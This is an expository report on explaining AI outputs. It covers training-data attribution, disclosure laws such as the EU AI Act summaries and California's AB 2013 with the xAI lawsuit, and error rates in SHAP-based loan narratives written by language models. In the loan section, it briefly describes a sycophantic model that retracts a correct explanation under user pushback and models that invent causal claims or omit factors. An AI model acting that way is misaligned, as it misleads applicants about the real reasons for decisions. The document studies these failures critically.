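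In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the method on small models they trained themselves. They trained each model twice, once on all the data and once without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. This identified facts a model learned only when those sentences were present. They then checked whether the sentences with the highest influence scores mentioned both Warsaw and Poland.

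At best, 35% of the top ten did so for a model trained on a collection of openly licensed texts, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. The methods did much better on one grammatical pattern, as in "There are few cars", which up to 86% of the top ten contained.

The low figures for facts are probably only partly due to errors by the methods. With one of the methods, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names. Frequent mentions of Warsaw can make a model more likely to answer "Warsaw", so some of these sentences probably did influence the model. Others seem to be side effects of the method. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the high ranking of fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." to a step in the calculation that gives more weight to single names in very short texts. They trained each model only once, and larger models may behave differently.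 However, they cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

Different methods for tracing a model's output to its training data can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company that wanted to deny using a publisher's articles could report only the method that gave those articles low scores.

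### How often the training data mentions a fact

Kandpal and colleagues asked whether models do better on facts that more training documents support. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

BLOOM-176B, the largest model tested with known training data, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around 10 documents in that data were relevant, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The questions with few relevant documents were not simply harder, since on another set of questions, people who could read the relevant background text did best on those with the fewest documents.

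To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again without any of the documents relevant to selected questions. This removed about 30% of the data. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The document counts were rough. In a manual check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% had some relevant information and 40% had none.

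These models are long obsolete, but later work finds the same pattern. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model's performance on a question correlates with how often the question's subject and answer occur together in its training data. For *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), researchers checked whether each of 700 sentences was true and sorted them into five groups by how often their entities occurred together. The share of true sentences rose with each step up in frequency. But the researchers caution that such counts can favour false claims about familiar names. "Lithium" and "liver" probably occur together in many medical documents, although the liver does not metabolise lithium.

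Experiments that remove data have complicated the causal claim. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed supporting sentences, their Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts that had at least ten such sentences fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some answers improved. With Warsaw removed, for instance, the model correctly chose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Kandpal and colleagues saw a larger effect, perhaps partly because they removed whole documents, which also takes away indirect clues.

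*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) supports that explanation. Researchers removed the Persian sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, but the model still got many of the facts right in Persian. It got some of those facts wrong in English, so it had probably not carried them over from English text. In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues edited training documents and repeated part of a model's training on the altered text. They also conclude that existing ways of finding relevant documents do not fully account for what a model knows.

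Document counts are therefore a reasonable guide to which subjects a model is likely to handle well, but not to where a particular statement came from.

### What outsiders can infer about closed models

Without access to the training data, outsiders can only infer what it contained from the model's behaviour. Asking the chatbot what it learned from produces only another generated answer. Changes in its answers are also hard to explain. Heersmink and colleagues found that ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1815 in March 2023 and to 1502 in July. They suggest that it may have learned from users' feedback, but OpenAI might also have changed the data or the model, or the second answer might have been better by chance.

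Public datasets give a rough idea of how well a closed model's data covers a subject. Kandpal and colleagues did not have GPT-3's training data, so they counted relevant documents in a similar public collection and scaled up the counts. They found the same trend as for the open models, but put the result in an appendix because of the uncertainty. Public datasets agree closely with each other, which makes such an estimate plausible for widely discussed facts. The estimate works less well if a developer has added licensed books or synthetic text that a public web collection would not contain.

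Outsiders can also estimate how recent a model's knowledge is by switching off web search, asking about events whose dates they know, and finding the date after which correct answers become rare. That date is likely to be earlier than when the developer stopped collecting text, because people keep writing about an event for years. A dataset that ends in June contains few pages about events in May, and models do worse on facts that few documents mention.

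Verb tense is another clue to which year a model treats as current, since it should tend to use the past tense for earlier years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the tenses that OLMo 2 models predict for different years with counts from their training data. An outsider could observe a closed model's tenses but could not compare them with its training data.

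A model's information can also be more current on some subjects than on others. A chatbot might report last spring's election results correctly and still give lithium advice from an old label, because more pages in its training data repeat the old advice than the new. If the patient received outdated advice, she could not tell whether the newer label was missing from the data or was included but had less effect.

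Finding out whether a particular text was in the training set is even harder. Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Bard to summarize *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, a book by the philosopher Andy Clark. Both produced decent summaries, but reviews and articles about the book could have been enough for that. A more technical test compares the probabilities that a model gives to the original wording and to a paraphrase. A much higher probability for the original suggests that the text was in the training set, but the original may also just be the more natural wording, or other documents may quote it. The test can also miss a text that was in the training set, because a text that appeared only once may barely affect the model's probabilities.

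An imperfect test is especially misleading when most candidate texts were not in the data. Suppose that a test flags 60% of the texts that were in the training set and 40% of those that were not, and that one candidate in ten was in it. The chance that a flagged text really was in the training set is

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 14%

Researchers can measure a test's error rates on a model like OLMo because they know which texts it was trained on. Applying those rates to a closed model means assuming that it memorises text in a similar way, which nobody outside the company can check.

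If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word without having it in the conversation or retrieving it, the passage was very likely in the training data. This is the strongest evidence of what a model was trained on, though it doesn't show which copy of the passage was used. A failure to reproduce a passage proves little, since developers can train models not to recite texts.

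## Disclosure of training data: law, practice and limits

Developers could spare outsiders much of this guesswork by publishing what they used to train a model, but few do so in any detail. The European Union and California now require at least a summary of the training data. Elon Musk's xAI has asked the courts to block the California law.

### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind a chatbot or image generator. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point or nothing. A company earns a point, for example, by naming its five largest sources of licensed data. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public material. Two team members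 scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. They averaged 31% on the 12 indicators for how they acquire data and 15% on the five for the data's properties. Those five cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero on all five. IBM got full marks on both sets, and without it the averages would be 25% and 8%.

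Companies that let anyone download their models don't necessarily disclose more about their training data. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all offer such downloads, but each earned only one of the five points for disclosing the data's properties, because it stated the data's size.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion in 2025. But IBM's score shows that a company can still choose to be open. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks and have reason to ask about its data. Someone who asks a consumer chatbot about lithium has much less influence over what its developer discloses.

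The mean total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies that scored poorly. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 49 in 2025, so the newcomers explain part of the fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the decline is real, however. For example, AI21 Labs published how much computation it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

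### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly the same models that the index covers, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". They must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the Commission released its instructions in July 2025, and providers had to publish from 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026.

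The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been finding and grading these summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, assesses 39 summaries and lists 20 models that apparently should have one but don't. The researchers graded each summary from A+ to F, separately for transparency and usefulness, based on the text of the Act and the Commission's explanatory note. The average was about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

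Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. The summaries were also often vague. Under the template, providers should list the internet domains they crawled, but AIAL found none that named specific websites. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated versions they had used. With that detail, an outsider could look up which pages a developer could have taken from the archive. If the version predated the current lithium label, for example, the model could not have learned the label's text from that source.

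AIAL also criticises noncommittal wording. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it applied the filter to the model in question.

The number of summaries has since doubled. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list that includes Claude Opus 5.5 from September 2026, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. In August, AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but the list now also includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 11 received better than a C+ for usefulness. None of the 11 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

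| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades are the judgments of researchers who want stronger disclosure, and AIAL calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, it may not legally need its own summary, though AIAL intends to treat such models as separate. The list also includes four of IBM's Granite models, even though an earlier Granite model earned IBM the highest score in the Transparency Index, so a company can evidently disclose a great deal without publishing the summary the EU requires.

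AIAL, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied. Those that have not complied risk fines, but AIAL does not report any.

### California's 12 topics

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites, and it covers systems released since the start of 2022. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the 12 topics that a summary must address:

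- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
- the types of data
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
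- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law does not require a searchable list of documents. Shen and colleagues trace how legislators weakened the bill after objections from industry, replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowing ranges instead of exact counts, and limiting the bill to generative AI.

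The published statements are similarly general. OpenAI's statement covers its systems together and divides their data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to Popular AI, it dates the start of data collection to around 2018. The lithium patient could learn from this statement that some of the chatbot's training data came from other users, but not whether any of it came from a medical journal. xAI's statement also uses broad groups, including public internet data and material from third parties.

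Google's statement covers services from Search to YouTube. In it, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's statement the most detailed of the three they compared, because the company attempts to address every topic and describes some of the processing. They still consider none of the three specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

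### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. On 4 March 2026, the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He ruled only that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, so the question of whether AB 2013 is constitutional remains open.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026). Three judges heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of them, Danielle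 Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI.

As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision on xAI's request for temporary relief. Until it rules, developers still have to publish their summaries.

### Trade secrets, free speech and privacy

According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI argues in its case that the law destroys the value of its trade secrets, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

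The trade secret argument is that knowing which data to collect is part of what makes one model better than another. In its reply to the appeals court, xAI wrote that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. xAI argues that a state that forces a company to publish a valuable secret is taking property without paying for it. Bernal accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret. But he found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, because the company had not explained how its datasets differ from its competitors'.

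Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic published their statements without apparent difficulty. This is weaker evidence against xAI than it seems, because OpenAI gave only broad categories. Its example shows that a company can safely publish a vague summary, but a summary that named particular datasets would be more useful to both readers and competitors. California defends the law by saying that it requires only high-level descriptions, which makes the law easier to justify but limits what anyone can learn from the disclosures.

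In its free speech challenge, xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that its law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which a state can require more easily. Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, quotes the state's claim to "an important governmental interest" in informing the public. Bernal applied an intermediate test. According to Transformer, a broad victory for xAI could endanger other AI disclosure laws, including New York's RAISE Act.

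Some free-speech advocates support California. In its brief to the court, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that governments need considerable leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products (*Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*).

In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), two lawyers who filed a brief against xAI, compare the summary to an ingredient label. They point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. This is a strong argument for openness, but those researchers could examine the dataset itself. A high-level summary would probably not have revealed the material, especially if the developer did not know it was there.

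Privacy, which is not among the three arguments Transformer lists, is a poor objection to publishing a summary of training data. A developer can say that its data contains personal information without identifying anybody. Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing the data itself. If the training set included posts from a forum for people with bipolar disorder, an open copy could expose what they had written about their illness, even if they had since deleted it.

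### Three gaps between disclosure and its aims

Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure laws tend to fail in three ways, which they call the specification, enforcement and impact gaps. Two of the ten researchers, Klyman and Bommasani, also worked on the Transparency Index, so the criticism comes partly from people who generally favour disclosure.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it makes companies publish. A California legislative committee hoped that AB 2013 would help with biased output, hallucination, privacy and copyright, but all 12 topics in the law call for documentation, meaning a description of the data. A writer who wants to know whether a company used her book needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which lets someone submit a document and learn whether it is in the training set. To judge whether the data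 represents a population fairly, an auditor would need a large random sample or the whole dataset.

Models tend to hallucinate more about facts that few training documents mention, so a reader would want to know how well the data covers her subject. She can't learn this from a disclosure of the total number of data points, because a dataset with trillions of tokens might contain only a handful of documents on lithium in older patients.

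Even a well-specified law needs enforcement. Supporters of AI disclosure often cite nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues point out that US regulators have rarely enforced the rules on food labels. In 1994, the FDA found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. From 1998 to 2008, it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

A summary of training data is harder to check than a food label, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a product. Researchers can sometimes test whether a developer used a dataset it named. To find a dataset the developer omitted, they would have to guess which one to test for, and a model's failure to reproduce a text would be weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

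The two laws also differ in how much a company risks by ignoring them. Shen and colleagues put the maximum EU fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. (They cite the AI Act's general article on penalties, but Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, has the same limits.) AB 2013 contains no penalties, so California would probably have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private party could sue only after losing money because of the missing disclosure, which would be difficult to prove. Because a company that reveals its use of copyrighted books may invite a much larger lawsuit, it could rationally decide to disclose as little as possible.

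The impact gap remains even if a company publishes an accurate and detailed summary. Most people would not read it, just as they don't read privacy policies. Those who did might find no better alternative, because developers generally train on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies can also adapt to a disclosure rule without changing what they do. After US law made sesame a labelled allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, since the penalty for listing it unnecessarily was low. Google's statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material is similarly low-risk, and doesn't help an author find out whether those datasets include her work.

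Shen and colleagues base these arguments on past disclosure rules and on how AB 2013 became law. They do not measure how summaries affect readers or companies, and they wrote too early to tell whether the EU's template would produce informative ones. AIAL's grades suggest that it can, since several small developers used it and earned an A+ for usefulness, but that most large companies have not used it to write informative summaries. Shen and colleagues favour having researchers, journalists and non-profits interpret information that consumers can't absorb, and AIAL's grading is an example of this.

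### What a summary could tell a reader

A reader usually wants to know about one explanation, but even a complete and truthful summary describes the training data as a whole. The table shows this difference for the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen, assuming the chatbot did not search the web.

| Question about the answer | What a good summary could show | What access to the data would add |
|---|---|---|
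| Could the model have learned the current lithium label? | When collection ended, which can rule the label out but cannot confirm that it was included | Whether the label is in the data |
| Did the developer use licensed medical literature? | The names of the licensed sources, if the summary lists them | How much of the literature is there |
| Is lithium well covered? | Very little, because summaries describe broad subject areas | The number of relevant documents |
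| Do independent sources support the claim? | Nothing | Whether the supporting documents are copies of one another |
| Did a particular document lead to this answer? | Nothing | A set of candidates, which researchers would still have to test on the model |

A summary is therefore most useful for ruling things out. If a developer states that it stopped collecting text in 2024, its model cannot have learned about a 2026 drug warning during training. OpenAI's statement that it began collecting around 2018 does not help here, because a reader needs the end date. The instructions that developers give to the people who write or rate example answers could also explain a good deal about a chatbot's answers, such as why it so often recommends asking a doctor. The Transparency Index has an indicator for these instructions, but they are not among AB 2013's 12 topics.

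A developer could give outsiders access to training data without publishing it, either by answering yes-or-no queries about individual documents or by letting an independent auditor search the data under a duty of confidentiality. Both methods would expose fewer personal details and trade secrets than publication. Shen and colleagues report that a US court has allowed copyright owners to inspect OpenAI's training data, but they warn that an inspector who searches only for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations.

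## Explaining another system's decision

Training data matters less when a chatbot is given the relevant facts. Suppose the lithium patient pastes in an alert from her pharmacy's software and asks what triggered it. If the alert doesn't contain the answer, the chatbot can only guess. Developers can avoid this by giving the language model figures from the system that made the decision. In a common setup, a separate model scores a patient or a loan applicant, a second program assigns each input a share of the score, and a language model turns the shares into prose.

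This should be safer than a self-explanation, because the figures exist before the language model writes anything, so someone can check the prose against them. But the explanation is faithful only if the prose matches the figures and the figures match what the scoring model did.

### From a score to a sentence

A popular method for calculating the shares is SHAP. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, describe SHAP as giving every input a positive or negative value for how much it raised or lowered a particular prediction. The values start from a baseline, usually the average prediction, and add up to the score:

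score = average score + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

An input's effect can depend on the other inputs, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. The average estimate is 12%. For one applicant, the estimate would be 17% based on her debts alone, 15% based on her postcode alone, and 24% based on both. Her debts raise the estimate by 5 points if they come first and by 9 if they come after her postcode, an average of 7. Her postcode raises it by 3 points if it comes first and by 7 if it comes after her debts, an average of 5. Her ten years with one employer lower the estimate by 3 points in any order.

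12% + 7 + 5 − 3 = 21%

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan. She would learn from a good narrative that her debts raised her estimated risk by 7 points and her postcode raised it by 5, that her long employment lowered it by 3, and that the total was just over the lender's limit.

Even with this narrative, she cannot tell exactly what would have changed the result. Without her postcode, the model's estimate would have been 17 − 3 = 14%, not the 16% she might get by subtracting the postcode's 5 points. The two figures differ because the postcode adds more when the model also uses information about her debts.

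### How the limits combine in a loan refusal

A language model could turn the 7 points into "Your debts leave you unable to absorb a setback, so you would probably miss payments." The figure shows only that her debts raised the estimate, and the language model added the causal claim. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A scoring model can predict well from an input that only correlates with the real cause.

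People make the same leap. One of the handwritten examples that Zytek and colleagues used to teach a language model the desired style says that a house "is cheaper because it has less above ground living space", although the SHAP value describes only the predicted price. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), which concerns explanations of personal sensor data, includes the useful audit question of whether an explanation introduces a causal mechanism that the evidence does not show.

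The narrative could also leave out the postcode, which would be convenient for the lender because a postcode can act as a stand-in for ethnicity. Martens and colleagues give a similar example in which a bank tells a woman that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, but hides that the model would have approved her if she had been a man. If a lender removes the postcode from the list before the language model sees it, the narrative can match the list perfectly and still omit a reason for the refusal.

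Suppose the applicant objects that her debts can't be the reason, because she has never missed a payment. A sycophantic model might reply that they played only a small part, although nothing about the score has changed. Suppose instead she objects that the debt figure is out of date. If she is right, the lender should correct the figure and run the scoring model again, not just reword the explanation.

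The language model might add that lenders generally want debts below 36% of income. That figure could come from anywhere in its training data, and this lender may have no such rule.

Opacity makes these faults hard to tell apart. If the applicant receives a paragraph that cites the 36% rule and omits her postcode, the rule may come from the lender's policy or from the language model's training. The postcode may be missing because the lender removed it, the instructions limited the number of factors, or the language model left it out. If she had the list of contributions, she could spot an omission by the language model, but not one the lender had made earlier.

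The list of important inputs can also be unreliable. Martens and colleagues note that an approximate SHAP calculation may pick out different inputs when it is repeated with another random seed. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026), several models learned to predict 10,000 artificial credit scores generated by a known formula. All had low error, but their SHAP values differed. In the formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than late payments (25 against 24 points on average), but for one neural network the order was reversed (22.6 against 25.4). Li treats such differences as a failure of the explanations, but the explanations could also be faithful to models that use the inputs differently. Either way, a correct explanation of one model's score may not correctly describe what makes someone a good borrower.

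### Inaccurate and persuasive

Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) argue in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* that an explanation misleads when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. They count it as inaccurate if it contains a false statement or misrepresents how the system works. For example, a system may recommend *The Bourne Identity* because people who liked James Bond films also liked it. An explanation that says the film was recommended for its spy hero describes the film correctly but misrepresents the system, which never considered the plot.

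Maes and colleagues argue that language models make such errors more dangerous because they write confidently and can easily adapt a message to each user. The models also tend to give a user's latest words more weight than the earlier context, which in the loan case would include the list of contributions. The company that owns the system may profit when users accept the recommendations, so it has little incentive to correct a persuasive error.

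The paper reviews other research and reports no new measurements. Its definition also fits recommendations better than refusals. A bad film recommendation does little harm to someone who ignores it, but a loan refusal takes effect whether or not the applicant believes the explanation. If she recognizes that the stated reason is false, she still doesn't know the real one. A persuasive false explanation is more harmful because it makes her less likely to ask for the real reason.

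Maes and colleagues suggest that explanations of uncertain predictions should be less persuasive. If the estimate is 21% and the limit is 20%, for example, the language model should make clear that the decision was close.

### How often the narratives are wrong

Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues (2025) built MAINLE, a system of four software agents that explains another model's classifications. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, they warn that language models can over-interpret the figures, omit some of them or invent causal claims. The warning includes no error rate, but other researchers have counted errors.

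In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 wrote 100 narratives about predictions from five datasets, one of them on credit risk. Each narrative had to cover the four inputs with the largest SHAP values. The researchers checked whether it correctly stated the inputs' order of importance, the direction of their effects and their values. Thirty narratives contained at least one error, including 3 of the 20 about credit. Most errors concerned the order, but the narratives gave the wrong direction for about 17 of the 400 effects. A narrative with that kind of error could tell a loan applicant that her long employment had counted against her when it had helped her.

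The researchers kept the worst of four sets of narratives to leave room for improvement, so 30% probably overstates the usual rate. But they did not count added causal claims, so their test would miss one narrative's claim that a student's past failures showed low engagement with education.

In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition that included omissions and unsupported causal claims. They read the narratives themselves and found errors in 22.2% of gpt-oss's, 32.5% of DeepSeek-R1's and 41.0% of Qwen3's. These were small versions, with 14 to 30 billion parameters. The rates may not apply to individual loan decisions, because the study covered five explanation methods and its SHAP figures described a model's overall behaviour.

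Zytek and colleagues reported better results for GPT-4o, which wrote 2,197 narratives from SHAP values. When the prompt contained no examples of the desired style, 98–100% of the narratives were accurate, depending on the prompt. With examples, the style improved but accuracy fell to 78–95%. They suggest that examples make the task more complex and may contain errors. GPT-4o also graded the narratives, and some of the lost accuracy came from grading errors. It marked down a correct narrative about a poisonous mushroom, and it failed every narrative about one set of computer files, perhaps because it could not check words like "larger".

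### Comparing the prose with the numbers

Software can catch many of these errors by comparing a narrative with the original figures. In He and Martens' system, a language model reads the narrative and extracts the rank, direction and value of each input in a fixed format. An ordinary program lists any mismatches between these entries and the SHAP table, and the language model then rewrites the narrative. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the extraction and rewriting, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two.

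More detailed feedback, which specified how to fix each error, unexpectedly worked less well, leaving 9 faulty narratives. Adding an agent to make the prose flow better reduced the accuracy of the ranking on four of the five datasets, probably because moving sentences can change which factor seems most important. The final count of 3 may also be too low, since the system that guided the revisions also counted the remaining errors.

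Mermigkis and colleagues instead had a second language model judge each narrative. The best checker, Qwen3, blocked 182 of the 209 faulty narratives by gpt-oss and wrongly rejected 18 of the 731 sound ones. (These counts come from the paper's results table, but the figure for blocked narratives in its text is 164.) DeepSeek-R1 blocked only 9 of the same 209, yet its accuracy was 76% because most of the narratives it approved were sound. A lender who looked only at accuracy would not notice that the check was nearly useless.

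The table compares error rates before and after these checks. For Mermigkis and colleagues' models, the last column gives the share of narratives accepted by the best checker that were faulty, calculated from their counts.

| Writer of the narratives | Source | Faulty before the check | Faulty after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | He and Martens | 30% | 3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | Mermigkis and colleagues | 22.2% | 3.6% |
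| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Mermigkis and colleagues | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | Mermigkis and colleagues | 41.0% | 6.9% |

Mermigkis and colleagues also sent 65 faulty narratives back for rewriting. The checkers accepted 63 or 64 of them within ten attempts, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-R1's record as a checker shows that acceptance does not prove a narrative was right. The researchers estimate that writing, checking and revising takes about three minutes per explanation, which is fast enough for a lender's refusal letter but too slow for a live chat.

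Detailed instructions helped the checkers. On narratives with inserted errors, removing a 15-point checklist lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 100% to 93.3% and gpt-oss's from 96.7% to 90%. Every version of the instructions kept a fixed format for the checker's verdict, so the experiment does not show how much the format contributed. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend constrained prompts, fixed output formats and a verification step, but did not test them.

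Ordinary software is better for checking numbers, since *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites evidence that language models are weaker at verifying figures than at judging general quality. If a narrative fails the check, Zytek and colleagues propose showing the user the original graph instead.

Added causal claims remain the hardest to catch. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, note that nobody can check such assumptions against a SHAP table, because the table does not contain them. They tried to judge plausibility by how predictable the text was to a language model, but He and Martens got uninformative results when they repeated this. A lender could avoid added causal claims by putting the three contributions into a template of fixed sentences, but the template couldn't answer the applicant's questions.

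### What the law requires an explanation to convey

Errors in these explanations matter legally because a refused applicant may have a right to the actual reasons. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment.

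The Court ruled that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

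A bare SHAP table would probably be too technical for this purpose, so a language model could help explain it in plain language. But the explanation must also be faithful to what was "actually applied", so a narrative that left out the postcode would not be enough. If the lender wants to tell the applicant what would have changed the result, it should run the scoring model on altered data, because subtracting SHAP values can give the wrong answer.

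Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The person or organisation that used the system must provide them. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness. The lender would therefore have to explain whether the score alone determined the decision or an employee also reviewed the application, which a SHAP narrative does not cover.

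Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July delayed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for the others. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, in a section on remedies, so a lender cannot safely assume that the delay covers it. But the right depends on a system's high-risk status, so it may have little practical force before December 2027.

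Li notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. In the example, the lender would have to name both the debts and the postcode.

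The commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A language model that adds a causal explanation therefore creates a risk of error by including something US law does not require. Naming the postcode would let the applicant know what to challenge, but it would not make using the postcode lawful, since that could still discriminate against a protected group.

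## How explanations affect readers' trust

A loan applicant given reasons for her refusal, or a patient given a paragraph about ibuprofen, still has to decide whether to believe the explanation. Many readers judge an answer by how convincing its explanation is. This works only if right answers come with more convincing explanations than wrong ones.

### How much a convincing explanation should count

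Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's answers about drugs are right, and that the lithium patient finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer with a convincing explanation is right is

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.72 / 0.89 ≈ 81%

The reader should have been 80% confident before reading the explanation, so she has learned almost nothing from it. If she found only 30% of the wrong answers' explanations convincing, a convincing explanation should raise her confidence to 0.72 / 0.78, or about 92%.

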